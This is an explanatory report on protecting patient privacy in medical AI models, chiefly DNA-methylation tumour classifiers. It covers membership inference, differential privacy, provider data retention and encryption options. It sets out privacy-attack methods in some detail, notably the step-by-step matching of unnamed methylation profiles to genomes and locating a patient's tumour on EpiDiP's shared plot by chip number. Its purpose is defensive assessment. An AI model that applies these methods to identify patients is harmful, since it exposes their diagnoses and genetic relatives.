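The boundary search needed about 2,500 queries per record, costing roughly $0.25, to match the best score-based attack. With fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks still beat the crude rule by four percentage points. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that a query limit would stop attackers, because they can open many accounts. *OSLO* (2024) presents a label-only attack that needs a single query.

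Limiting the number of queries also doesn't help if the provider returns scores. The attack that Knolle and colleagues audited needs only one query for the target record, and that query looks like any other request for a diagnosis.

Where the provider returns only labels, a limit on queries makes more sense for a hospital service than for a public website. Hospitals have contracts and named users, so it is difficult to open 50 false accounts to get around the limit. A laboratory that sends a few samples a day has no reason to submit 2,500 nearly identical copies of one of them, and software can detect such copies.

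If a model returns only a label, clinicians can't apply a 0.9 cutoff, add up the scores of the subclasses in a family, follow up a score of 0.75 with a gene test, or adjust the result for a clinic where the disease is rarer. The provider could apply the cutoff itself and return "subclass match", "family match only" or "no match", which is a very coarse form of rounding.

The provider can give different users different outputs. A hospital laboratory that needs the scores for diagnosis can receive them under contract, while users of a free research platform get only the coarse categories. This would not stop a dishonest employee at the hospital, but it would reduce the number of people who could attempt a score-based attack.

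### Passing the knowledge to a second model

In distillation, developers train a "teacher" model on private records and use it to label a different set of data. They then train a "student" model to reproduce those labels and release only the student. They never train the student on the private records.

Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, tried this at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. Their teacher models used imaging reports and oncologists' notes to predict whether the patient had cancer, whether it had progressed and whether it had responded to treatment. For the teacher that used notes, they had 39,191 notes from 3,588 patients. This teacher labelled 141,377 discharge summaries from a public database, and the student learned from the labelled summaries. The student's diagnostic AUC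 was above 0.90 for all three questions, both at Dana-Farber and at a second cancer centre in New York.

The private records did contribute something. When the researchers used a general language model as the teacher instead, the student's AUC at Dana-Farber was 0.48 for the presence of cancer, 0.86 for progression and 0.83 for response.

The evidence that distillation protects privacy is much weaker. Kehl and colleagues attacked a deliberately overfitted version of the teacher and got an attack AUC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.82), compared with 0.55 (0.43 to 0.66) for its student. But they report that this student had failed to learn from the overfitted teacher and gave nearly the same output for every document, so it had little to leak and was useless for diagnosis. The experiment shows that an overfitted teacher leaks, but it provides little evidence on whether a useful student does,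 because they did not attack the students that worked.

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, attacked student models directly and found that distillation alone gives only limited privacy. A teacher that has memorised an unusual record also gives different outputs for inputs that resemble it, and the student learns to reproduce them. The attacks worked even when nobody had queried the teacher on its training records, and they worked best when the teacher's and student's data were similar.

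That is a problem because similar data also make a better student. Kehl and colleagues found that their imaging student transferred to the New York hospital somewhat better than their notes student. They suggest this is partly because the public imaging reports resembled Dana-Farber's more closely than the discharge summaries resembled oncologists' notes.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* tested two more elaborate versions on everyday photographs, and both also failed to protect the most exposed records. One, SELENA, trains many teachers on overlapping parts of the data and labels each record using only the teachers that never saw it. The other generates artificial images for the student to learn from. Earlier evaluations had missed most of the leakage because they averaged over all records or used attacks that ignored how the defence worked.

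Distillation would work poorly for the Heidelberg classifier. The student model would need thousands of tumour profiles from other patients, including enough examples of each rare subclass, and patients with rare tumours are hard to find. Distillation can also carry over an attribute that a provider has secretly encoded in its scores.

### Training with clipping and noise

Some leakage comes from training for longer than necessary, as in Askari and Golnari's chest X-ray experiment, so developers should shorten training where they can before they try other protections.

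Reducing overfitting does not always reduce leakage. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained an image model on shifted copies of each picture, a standard way to help models generalize. Accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, but the attack that submits shifted copies became stronger. Of the training methods they tried, only differential privacy and a heavy penalty on large parameter values consistently reduced leakage, and both also reduced accuracy.

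The usual version of differential privacy for neural networks is called DP-SGD. It limits the influence of each record, and each round works like this:

1. The software draws a random batch of training records.
2. For each record separately, it computes the gradient, a list of the changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that record.
3. If the length of this list (the square root of the sum of squares) exceeds a fixed limit C, the software shrinks the whole list to length C. This step is called clipping.
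4. It adds up the clipped lists and adds random noise to every entry, drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation is a chosen multiple of C.
5. It updates the model with the noisy total.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the clipping limit C is 1. A record with the gradient (3, 4) has a gradient length of 5, so clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8). Without clipping, an unusual tumour might produce a gradient 50 times as long as an ordinary one, but after clipping neither gradient can be longer than C. The noise then makes it difficult to tell whether any particular record contributed. Each training round still leaks a little information, and the developers add up the leakage over all rounds to get a total, epsilon.

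### What epsilon promises

The guarantee compares two training runs that differ by one record. For anything an attacker might observe about the finished model,

$$\Pr[\text{observation with the record}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[\text{observation without it}] + \delta$$

The same holds with the two runs swapped. The term δ is a tiny allowance for failure, typically less than one in the number of records. Without it, the formula says that the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule can never exceed e^ε, whatever the attacker knows and however many queries the attacker makes. This gives a ceiling on every measure of attack success in the audit:

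| Epsilon | Highest likelihood ratio | Highest probability of membership, starting from 10% | Most members caught at one false accusation per 1,000 non-members | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.27% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 20 | 69% | 2% | 0.95 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% | Almost all | 0.9997 |

With an epsilon of 1, an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion can never get above about 23%. With an epsilon of 8, the guarantee alone allows the same attacker to reach near certainty. These upper limits apply to any method with the same epsilon. The noise in DP-SGD allows tighter limits, and real attacks may fall well short of them.

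### Patients with several records

The standard differential privacy guarantee covers one record, but many patients contribute several. If a patient contributes five images and the per-image epsilon is 1, the patient's worst-case epsilon is 5, and the highest possible likelihood ratio rises from 2.7 to 148. In the mammogram collection that Knolle and colleagues audited, each woman contributed about 19 images on average, so a per-image epsilon of 1 would guarantee the average patient almost no protection.

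Knolle and colleagues tested this on the mammograms and the ECGs. They trained 200 models at each of several levels of epsilon and repeated the per-patient audit. Attacks became less successful as epsilon fell, and in most settings no patient's AUC exceeded the ceiling for a single record. At an epsilon of 1, some patients' AUCs exceeded it, which was possible because the ceiling applies to each record and a patient can have several. The researchers conclude that protecting everyone requires a guarantee per patient.

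In a per-patient guarantee, the two training runs differ by all of one patient's records, and the software clips the combined contribution of those records. This usually lowers accuracy, since a woman with 19 mammograms can then influence the model no more than a woman with one. Developers must also know which records belong to the same patient. The skin photographs in the audit had no patient identifiers, so nobody could give those patients such a guarantee.

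### The cost in accuracy

In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues trained models on three medical image collections at widely different values of epsilon. For two of the collections, they report a correlation coefficient, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect prediction. For the third, a set of liver scans, they report the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, also out of 100.

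| Task | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 20 or 32 | Epsilon of a billion or more | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology images (large collection) | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Skin lesions (10,015 images) | 15.6 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Outlining the liver | 42.8 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Outlining liver tumours | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

The model trained on the large collection kept 90% of its performance at an epsilon of 1, while the skin model was close to guessing. Models trained on small collections lose more performance because each record is used in a larger share of the training rounds, so developers have to add more noise to reach the same epsilon. Ziller and colleagues trained every model from scratch, which made the task harder.

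A good starting point can recover much of the loss. *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compares three starting points for chest X-ray models trained on five collections: a model already trained on labelled everyday photographs, one trained on unlabelled photographs, and one trained on a separate set of chest X-rays for the same five findings. The table gives the diagnostic AUC, with epsilon below 1 for the protected models.

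| Collection (training images) | No protection | Started from chest X-rays | Started from unlabelled photographs | Started from labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (15,000) | 0.928 | 0.894 | 0.795 | 0.714 |
| ChestX-ray14 (86,524) | 0.777 | 0.744 | 0.631 | 0.610 |
| PadChest (88,480) | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| CheXpert (128,355) | 0.823 | 0.771 | 0.692 | 0.680 |
| UKA-CXR (153,537) | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.791 | 0.741 |

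Pretraining the model on chest X-rays cut the loss in AUC to between 0.03 and 0.06, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 with pretraining on labelled photographs. Relaxing epsilon from below 1 to between 3 and 10 then improved the AUC by at most 0.02. In this study, pretraining data mattered far more than epsilon, so a developer with good pretraining data has little reason to accept a weak privacy guarantee.

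However, the epsilon guarantee covers only patients in the protected stage of training. The best starting point came from training on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, one of the collections in which Knolle and colleagues found highly exposed patients. Ziller and colleagues reject starting from a private medical collection for this reason. Using records already open to researchers is easier to defend, but the guarantee still doesn't cover those patients.

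### Patients in small groups

Clipping and noise affect small groups most. The noise in each round is the same size whether a group contributes three records or 300, and clipping caps what each record can add. If a developer trained a neural network on the Heidelberg profiles in batches of 500, an average subclass would supply about three records per batch, and their capped contributions could easily be lost in the noise. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) states more generally that models already learn less about under-represented patients and that differential privacy makes this worse.

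Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured the effect of privacy protection by sex and age. Differences in AUC between men and women stayed mostly small. Differences between age groups were larger and depended heavily on the images used for pretraining. In PadChest, the gap in sensitivity (the share of true cases the model detects) between age groups was 0.1 percentage points without protection. With protection, it reached 19.5 points in models pretrained on unlabelled photographs but at most 0.8 points in those pretrained on chest X-rays.

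The 19.5-point gap occurred at the loosest privacy level, with epsilon between 3 and 10. With epsilon below 1, the gap was 14.3 points. Stronger privacy alone therefore can't explain the gap, and some of the variation probably comes from how the noise shifts the model's decision thresholds. The figures for VinDr-CXR, the smallest collection, are even less reliable. Its gap in AUC between age groups rose from 1.6 to as much as 12.2 percentage points, but the test set contained only 69 images of people over 70, only three of which showed a partly collapsed lung.

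A brain tumour classifier with 184 subclasses would probably fare worse with DP-SGD than a chest X-ray model with five findings, because many of its classes are small. DP-SGD also needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't use, so the Heidelberg developers would have to use a different private method or switch to a neural network. They would then have to check every rare subclass separately, because average accuracy could be 95% even if the model no longer recognised a subclass that changes a child's treatment.

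### Disagreement about an acceptable epsilon

Ziller and colleagues argue for very large epsilons when small ones would ruin the model. Their concern was image reconstruction, where an attacker recovers a patient's scan. In their test, hospitals kept their own data and sent only model updates to a malicious server that coordinated the training. The server controlled the network's design and made it process one image at a time. It added layers at the front of the network so that it could calculate the image exactly by dividing one part of the update by another.

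Without differential privacy, this attack recovered every image. With epsilon at a billion for the two smaller collections and a trillion for the large one, it recovered none, because even slight noise spoils the division. With epsilon at a thousand trillion, it recovered 39% of the liver scans almost exactly. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. They regard membership inference as much less relevant in practice, since the attacker must already have the patient's record.

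They also warn against using their results to justify an arbitrarily large epsilon. The theoretical ceiling on reconstruction at those levels is 100%, so nothing rules out a better attack. Even at an epsilon of 20, the worst-case ceiling was 22% for the skin images and 74% for the liver scans.

Knolle and colleagues reach a stricter conclusion, although two of them, Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis, also worked on the earlier study. They are concerned with attackers learning whether a patient was in the training data, rather than reconstructing the data. They are optimistic that strong privacy guarantees need not reduce accuracy much, and cite Ziller and colleagues among others in support. But in that study the loss of accuracy became negligible only at enormous epsilons, and models trained on the small datasets performed badly at an epsilon of 1.

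Large epsilons are worrying partly because the mathematics mostly doesn't overstate the leak, as Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. Auditors plant one odd record in the training data, such as a mislabelled image, and test how reliably they can detect it. This gives a minimum for the true epsilon, and that minimum has come within about 30% of the theoretical value in a wide range of settings. An epsilon of 8 can therefore mean a real leak for the most exposed record, but not necessarily for an ordinary patient, because auditors choose the planted record to be easy to detect.

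Adding light noise during training can still be the best practical option. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, well-tuned DP-SGD protected the most exposed records better than any of the five defences without formal guarantees, at similar accuracy. The noise was so light that DP-SGD's own formal guarantee was meaningless. According to the paper, epsilon can exceed 100 million at the highest accuracies.

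Modi and colleagues filter out suspicious records during training. This reduced the measured leak to almost zero, with little loss of accuracy and without weakening the formal guarantee set by epsilon. They acknowledge that the audits may have missed some leakage. The filter works by removing outliers, and a rare tumour looks like one. They found only mild effects on minority groups when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records, but a subclass with 41 profiles may be too small.

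The choice of protection should depend on what being in the training data reveals about a patient. For the immunotherapy model, a per-patient epsilon near 1 is a sensible target because everyone in the training data has cancer. If the model doesn't work at that level, the developers should restrict who can query it. For a model trained on a broad hospital population, light noise and a per-patient audit are easier to defend. In both cases, "trained with differential privacy" is too vague to assess. A buyer needs to know epsilon and δ, whether they apply to a record or a patient, which stages of training they cover, and how exposed the most exposed patients were in the audit.

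### Protection when the model answers

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from each training record, but not what its answers reveal about the patient being tested. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protection that works when the model answers and needs no retraining.

For each query, the software makes 1,000 or 5,000 copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs them all through the model and returns the most common label. If one label wins clearly, small changes to the input can't alter the answer. The size of the safe region is

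$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get the winning label, p_B is the same for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. Any two inputs within that distance get the same label, so the label can't help an outsider tell them apart. The guarantee can fail with a small probability, which Jin and colleagues set at 1%.

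A test of this protection used 100,000 medical insurance records and a model that labels people as high-risk. The attacker saw a "high-risk" label, knew everything about the person except age, and tried to work out which ages fitted. Without protection, the typical range of possible ages was 23.5 years wide. The strongest protection widened it to 30 years, but the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84%. A milder setting gave 27.7 years at 93% accuracy, which is still a large loss of accuracy for about four more years of uncertainty.

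The method did better against model inversion, in which an attacker queries a face classifier repeatedly to build a typical image of one class. The attack's success rate fell from 73% to 4% at the strongest setting. A milder setting reduced it to 21% and kept accuracy at 98.4%, while DP-SGD lowered accuracy to 61.7% for a similar result.

Jin and colleagues did not test membership inference, and they present the method as an addition to differential privacy rather than a replacement. Label-only attacks measure how much a record must change before the model labels it differently. An attacker could measure this on the smoothed model too, and might still be able to distinguish training records. The method also returns no calibrated score, needs at least 1,000 times as much computation for each answer, and sometimes gives no answer (up to 8% of cases in the insurance test).

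Jin and colleagues also compared it with randomised response, which sometimes replaces the correct label with a random one. This works for surveys, where only the totals matter, but a pathologist can't use a service that deliberately returns some wrong diagnoses.

Smoothing, rounding and query limits work only when users reach the model through the provider's software. If the provider hands over the model file, as it may for an on-site installation, whoever holds the file can run the model without these protections. The limits set by differential privacy are part of the model itself, so they apply wherever it runs.

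## Finding out what an outside provider sees and keeps

When a provider keeps the model on its own servers, the hospital has to send the patient's file there, and the provider has the result before the hospital does. Services differ greatly in what they do with the file and the result afterwards. A hospital can find out by asking:

1. What do you record each time we submit a case: the file, the result, the user's account, the network address?
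2. How long do you keep each of these, including in backups?
3. Which of your staff can open a patient's file or result, and do you log it when they do?
4. Which other companies hold or handle a copy?
5. May you use our files or results to develop your products, and can we refuse and still use the service?
6. If we ask you to delete a case, which copies disappear, and when?

The law requires a contract that covers some of this, but a vague answer can satisfy a contract and still leave the hospital guessing.

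### Where encryption stops

Providers often reply that they encrypt data "in transit and at rest", which answers none of the six questions. Encryption in transit keeps someone tapping the line from reading the file on its way to the provider, and encryption at rest keeps a thief who takes the disk from reading what is stored on it.

A random forest compares the actual methylation values with cutoffs, so the server has to decrypt the file into its working memory. It then runs the trees and writes out the scores in readable form. The provider's software can then copy the file or the scores anywhere, and an administrator who controls the machine can read them. Error logs are a common weak point, because a program that crashes may write the data it was handling into a log that many more people can open. The provider usually holds the key to the disk as well, so encryption at rest does little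 to keep out its own staff.

Some services don't even require encryption in transit. The home page of EpiDiP, the Basel tumour service, lists both an encrypted and an unencrypted address for each of its two current sites.

### What tumour services do with an upload

Some users of the Heidelberg research platform shared their uploads for development under its licence, and Sill and colleagues describe the results. Many of the tumours fitted none of the 91 classes in version 11. The researchers plotted the profiles so that similar ones lay close together, looked for clusters that matched no known type, and checked them with sequencing and tissue staining. One cluster was a rare tumour with features of both nerve cells and their supporting cells, which the World Health Organization now recognises. A gene fusion that drugs can target recurs in another cluster.

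No single hospital would have found these types easily. The researchers estimate that ten new cases of a typical rare subclass, which accounts for about one case in 4,300, would take 2.9 years to appear at a rate of 1,236 cases a month. Reuse therefore has a medical benefit, and a hospital may well want to agree to it. But the laboratory accepts the licence, and the patient may never hear of it.

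A provider may also keep files that it doesn't reuse, so a hospital that refuses development use should ask whether its files stay on the server. The database that Sill and colleagues used holds about as many samples as the platform had analysed, which suggests that the platform kept most files after returning the result. If a profile helped to train version 12.8, deleting the file doesn't change the model, and a membership inference attack could still detect the profile's influence.

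EpiDiP depends on keeping files because it places each tumour on a shared plot, where the pathologist looks at which known tumours lie nearest. Hench, Hultschig and colleagues (2024) report in *EpiDiP/NanoDiP* that the plot held about 30,000 profiles, including public uploads since 2019. Under the terms on EpiDiP's *IDAT File Uploader for UMAP and CNV Plots (v2.0)*, the operators log all activity, keep a copy of every uploaded file and continuously compare it with all earlier ones. They promise not to share the files publicly and to keep no identifier except the chip number. The terms set no time limit on keeping the files and offer no way to request deletion.

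The files stay private, but the plot reveals some of their contents. The server recalculates the plot about every hour, and clicking on a dot opens that tumour's chromosome plot. EpiDiP's *User Manual*, last updated in 2020, describes a system without password protection in which pointing at a dot shows its chip number. Anyone who knows a patient's chip number, perhaps from a laboratory worklist, could find the tumour and infer its type from neighbouring dots.

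The manual also shows how copies can reach companies that a hospital wouldn't think to ask about. In 2020, the encrypted version of the viewer passed chromosome plots through an outside web host, shinyapps.io. Users who wanted to label the dots with their own biopsy numbers and diagnoses put them in a Google spreadsheet and gave EpiDiP the link. EpiDiP loaded the sheet into temporary memory and stored nothing, but Google kept the sheet and a history of every change, so a biopsy number deleted from the sheet would remain in the history. EpiDiP's backup site holds most data from before September 2023 as well as its own uploads, so a deletion would have to cover both the main and backup sites.

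EpigenCentral, a Canadian platform for exploring epigenetic patterns in research data, leaves most of the responsibility to its users. Its *Terms of Use* allow only "de-identified (coded)" data. Users must make sure that the files contain nothing identifying, that the patient has consented, and that someone removes the data if the patient withdraws consent. EpigenCentral accepts no responsibility for theft of the data, and users agree to cover its liability if someone gains unauthorised access to the platform. It can change the terms by publishing a new version on its website. This may be reasonable for a research tool, but a hospital that used such a service for diagnosis would carry nearly all the risk.

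The developers of the University of Tübingen's *Meningioma Methylation Cluster Classifier* recommend running the Heidelberg classifier first to confirm the diagnosis. A laboratory that does this through both websites sends the patient's file to two providers, and needs to find out what each one sees and keeps.

### What "de-identified" means for a methylation file

*Epigenome data release* (Dyke, Cheung and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes anonymised data from coded data, for which somebody keeps a key to the names. Files that a hospital uploads for diagnosis are coded. It is harder to tell whether someone without the key could work out whose file it is.

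DNA methylation chips make it easier to identify patients because some of their probes read common genetic variants instead of methylation. *Identifying mislabeled and contaminated DNA methylation microarray data* describes 65 such probes on an older chip and 59 on its successor, which laboratories use to detect sample mix-ups. As few as 30 to 80 independent variants can be enough to identify one person, according to *Privacy of single-cell gene expression data* (Cho, 2024).

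So few are enough because two unrelated people are very unlikely to match at all of them. If a variant's two versions, A and B, are equally common, a quarter of people have AA, half have AB and a quarter have BB. Two unrelated people then have the same genotype with probability 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375. The chance that they match at 30 such variants is 0.375³⁰, or about one in 6 trillion. Real variants are less evenly split and some readings fail, but 59 probes leave plenty of room for error.

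Ordinary methylation values carry genetic information too, because a variant can change the methylation of the DNA near it. Backes, Berrang and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Personal DNA Methylation Profiles by Genotype Inference*, used this to match unnamed methylation profiles to genomes:

1. Using people for whom they had both kinds of data, they found places where a variant goes with higher or lower methylation.
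2. For each place, they fitted three bell curves to the methylation levels, one each for people with no copies, one copy and two copies of the variant.
3. They took an unnamed profile and used Bayes' rule to turn the methylation level at each place into probabilities for the three genotypes.
4. They scored each candidate genome by averaging, over all places, the probability that the profile gave to the genotype the candidate really has. The highest score was the best match.
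5. They accepted the match only if its score was far above the others, typically five or six standard deviations above the average candidate.

The probabilities come from the same kind of calculation as in the warfarin study, with a methylation level in place of the dose. In an invented example, the level at one place gives probabilities of 16% for no copies, 77% for one and 7% for two. A candidate with one copy therefore scores 0.77 at this place, and a candidate with two copies scores 0.07. A single place is weak evidence, but the differences add up across many places.

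With 75 candidate genomes, the best match was the right person 97.5% of the time. Accuracy stayed the same when the researchers added 2,504 genomes from a public collection. Twenty places were enough to reach the highest accuracy. At every size, some cutoff rejected all the wrong matches and kept all the right ones. When the person's own genome was missing, the best match was their mother or child about 70% of the time. The cutoff could reject those matches too, but an attacker who relaxed it could find the person's family.

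Backes and colleagues searched for matches among more than 2,500 genomes, but they had methylation profiles for only 75 people, 42 of whom were mothers and children in 21 pairs. The 2,504 added genomes served only as incorrect candidates. The conditions also favoured the attack. The profiles came from blood and were produced by sequencing, which covers about 28 million sites, instead of a chip, which covers several hundred thousand. The researchers read the genotypes from the same sequencing data as the methylation, so an error could appear in both and still produce a match. They also seem to have chosen the informative places using the whole group, including people they later tested.

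In *MethylGenotyper*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to the hospital's, using ordinary methylation chips. In 4,662 blood samples from China, they read 4,319 variants with 98.26% agreement with genotypes from a separate test. They also found 255 pairs of closely related samples. Their method fits its curves across many samples at once, so a provider with thousands of files can use it, but a laboratory with a handful can't.

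Tumours are harder to match than blood because many have lost stretches of chromosome, and a patient with AB at a variant in a lost stretch can look like AA or BB. Matching can still work in cancer, though. Dyke and colleagues found 1,306 ordinary chip probes that matched leukaemia cells to normal cells by genotype. None of these three studies tested brain tumours, but matching needs so few variants that it would probably still work for most of them.

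A match only identifies the patient if the attacker has a genome with a name attached, and researchers disagree about how much that reduces the danger. Philibert and colleagues (2014), in *Methylation array data can simultaneously identify individuals and convey protected health information*, warned of the risk after finding over 1,000 informative positions on the chip. Joly, Dyke and colleagues (2015) replied in *Risk of re-identification of epigenetic methylation data* that the implications for data sharing needed a more nuanced response. Dyke and colleagues call the remaining risk very small, whereas Backes and colleagues put it close to 100% and want the research community to reconsider open databases. Much of the gap arises because Backes and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeds once someone has the genome, while Dyke and colleagues also took into account the need to obtain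 it. The review *A decade of research on genetic privacy* (2025) takes a middle position, describing the risk in properly maintained databases as "at present not significant" but also "non-trivial".

Genomes linked to names are becoming easier to find. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* describes how researchers uploaded 700,000 variants from an anonymous study participant to GEDmatch, a genealogy website, and found the person's surname through relatives. A methylation chip yields fewer than 1% as many variants, so the same method may not work directly.

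Without a named genome, the provider can also use the 59 built-in probes as a fingerprint to tell that two files came from the same person, even if two hospitals sent them under different codes. It could then link a first operation to a recurrence years later. Removing the built-in probes wouldn't prevent this, because the 1,306 additional probes that Dyke and colleagues found would remain, and 607 of those have no known variant where the probe binds. A laboratory may not be able to trim the file, since EpiDiP accepts only files of the expected size.

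EpiDiP does not accept raw data from nanopore sequencing, which reads the DNA itself, "for legal reasons". Sequencing data reveal more than the chip files it accepts, but those files also contain enough variants to single out a person. A file without a name can therefore fairly be called "de-identified", but someone might still be able to trace it. EpigenCentral requires its users to promise not to try to identify patients. A hospital should ask its provider to promise the same, and also not to link files from different hospitals.

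### Logs at general AI companies

A hospital, or a software supplier acting for it, may also send results to a general-purpose language model, for example to turn a pathology report into a letter to the patient. The AI company then has the diagnosis in plain text, often with more clinical detail than a tumour classifier receives.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs by default for all use of its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. These logs may contain the text a customer sent and the model's answer. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some API features also store data for other reasons, so a customer has to check which features its software uses.

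Customers can apply to have their content left out of the logs, but OpenAI has to approve them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises these customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, and that its staff can't review the content. It also promises that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. The announcement previews safety checks that look across several interactions, which OpenAI describes as compatible with zero retention. Comparing a request with an earlier one requires keeping some trace of the earlier one, so a hospital should ask what that trace contains and how long OpenAI keeps it.

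The promise binds only OpenAI. A supplier whose product connects the hospital to the API may keep its own copy of every report, and may never have applied for zero retention. Terms can also differ between products. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ChatGPT for Healthcare separately from the API and the office versions of ChatGPT. A hospital can compare the terms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on the same points: the default retention for abuse monitoring, who may read the logs, whether opting out needs approval, and which features the opt-out doesn't cover.

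### When a supplier loses the data

In June 2024 criminals hacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory testing for several large London hospitals, and later published stolen files online. The files included patients' names, dates of birth, NHS numbers and descriptions of blood tests. Even without a result, the description of a test can show what a doctor suspected.

A US case from 2019 shows the value of sending less data. Intruders broke into the systems of a debt-collection agency that held data on almost 20 million customers of two laboratory companies, Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp. The stolen data included financial details, but both companies said they had never given the agency test results. A hospital using a tumour classifier can take the equivalent precaution by sending a code instead of a name and keeping the key itself. An intruder at the provider would then have to match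 the files to named genomes, which is much harder than reading a name.

### What an observer can learn from encrypted traffic

Encryption in transit hides what a message contains, but not who sent it, where it went, when, or roughly how long it was. In 2010 Shuo Chen of Microsoft Research and three colleagues showed that they could work out which illnesses and medicines a user had selected on a health website by watching its encrypted traffic, because each choice produced messages of a characteristic size.

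The size of an upload to a tumour classifier reveals little, because raw files from one type of chip are all about equally large. The length of the reply can reveal more. If a service returns a text report listing every class with a score above 0.3, as the Heidelberg website did in 2018, a confident result takes one line and a split result takes two or three, so a longer reply suggests an uncertain diagnosis. Timing also reveals a little. If a small hospital uploads one file a few days after its only brain operation that week, an observer who knows about the operation can guess whose file it is.

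The observer needs access to the network, for example as an internet company or an intruder in the hospital's systems, and learns far less than the provider does. The provider can easily defend against this by padding every reply to the same length, and the laboratory by uploading files in batches at fixed times. Neither measure protects EpiDiP's shared plot, because visitors can download the position of every dot as a spreadsheet. Someone who did so every hour could see which dots were new and which tumour types they were among.

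## Getting a result without showing it to the provider

A provider cannot log, reuse or lose a result that it never had in readable form. A hospital can keep results from the provider by running the model on its own computers. It can also use homomorphic encryption, which lets the provider compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result, or secure multi-party computation, in which several parties each hold a fragment of the data that is meaningless on its own and compute the result together. Another option is confidential computing, in which the model runs in a hardware-protected area designed to be unreadable to the machine's operator.

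| Option | What the provider learns | What the hospital learns about the model | Speed | Accuracy | What the hospital must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site | Nothing, if the software sends nothing out | Everything in the model file | No slowdown | Unchanged | Its own computers and staff, and the installed software |
| Homomorphic encryption | Who sent a request, and when | From the label alone to nearly the whole model, depending on the design | Milliseconds if only the last stage runs encrypted, up to hours for a whole model | Usually unchanged, lower with crude approximations | The encryption, its own handling of the key, and usually that the provider follows the protocol |
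| Multi-party computation | Who sent a request, and when | Usually only the results | Depends on the network | Nearly unchanged | That the parties do not pool their fragments |
| Confidential computing | Who sent a request, and when | Usually only the results | A few per cent to 40% slower | Unchanged | The chip maker, the program, and whoever can touch the machine |

Only the on-site option hides the request itself, and a request for a brain tumour test already reveals a good deal. With the other three, it is also unclear whether the provider still has legal duties towards the patient.

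### Running the model on site

The simplest option for the Heidelberg classifier is to run it on site. Epignostix already offers a version for this, intended for routine use, that runs on a standard laptop. Hench and colleagues in Basel got version 11 from DKFZ, installed it locally and ran 798 of their own cases through it.

The same group's NanoDiP software works offline on small, cheap computers, and laboratory staff without programming skills operate it. It produces the final report about 90 minutes after the tissue arrives, because it reads the DNA with a nanopore sequencer instead of a chip. This method does not work on tissue preserved in paraffin, which is how pathology laboratories store most samples.

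An on-site installation has drawbacks too. The model's owner gives up control of the file, and anyone who copies it can test whether particular patients were in the training data, without a query limit. The hospital has to install updates itself, and a laboratory that stayed on version 11 would miss the confident labels that version 12.8 gives to many more tumours. The provider also stops receiving the unusual cases from which it discovers new tumour types, unless the hospital chooses to share them. A program that runs on site may still send data out. A laboratory can check by disconnecting the computer from the network and seeing whether the classifier still works.

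Alternatives to running the model locally make sense when the owner won't release the model or the hospital can't run it. Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) concede in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* that running the model locally is simpler than their encrypted design if the client may hold the model.

### Adding numbers without reading them

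Homomorphic encryption sounds impossible until you see a small case. In the Paillier scheme, the hospital chooses two secret prime numbers and publishes their product, N. Anyone can then encrypt a number m by choosing a random number r and computing

$$\text{Enc}(m) = (1+N)^m \times r^N \bmod N^2$$

where "mod N²" means the remainder after dividing by N². Take the primes 3 and 5, so N is 15 and N² is 225. With r = 2, the number 3 encrypts to 53. With r = 7, the number 4 encrypts to 223. A server that knows neither number multiplies 53 by 223 and gets 11,819, which leaves a remainder of 119. The hospital, which knows the primes, decrypts 119 and gets 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

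Anyone can factor 15, so real keys are hundreds of digits long. Because r is random, the same number looks different each time the hospital encrypts it. Paillier can only add encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply them, but they need much more computation, and many can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the result becomes unreadable.

### The private tumour classifier

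Backes and colleagues matched unnamed methylation profiles to genomes in a 2017 paper that also proposed a remedy. They rebuilt MethPed, an existing random forest that sorts children's brain tumours into nine subtypes from 900 methylation levels, so that the provider never sees the profile or the diagnosis. MethPed's developers had trained it in the ordinary way on 472 tumours, so the scheme protects only the patient being tested, not the patients whose tumours were used for training.

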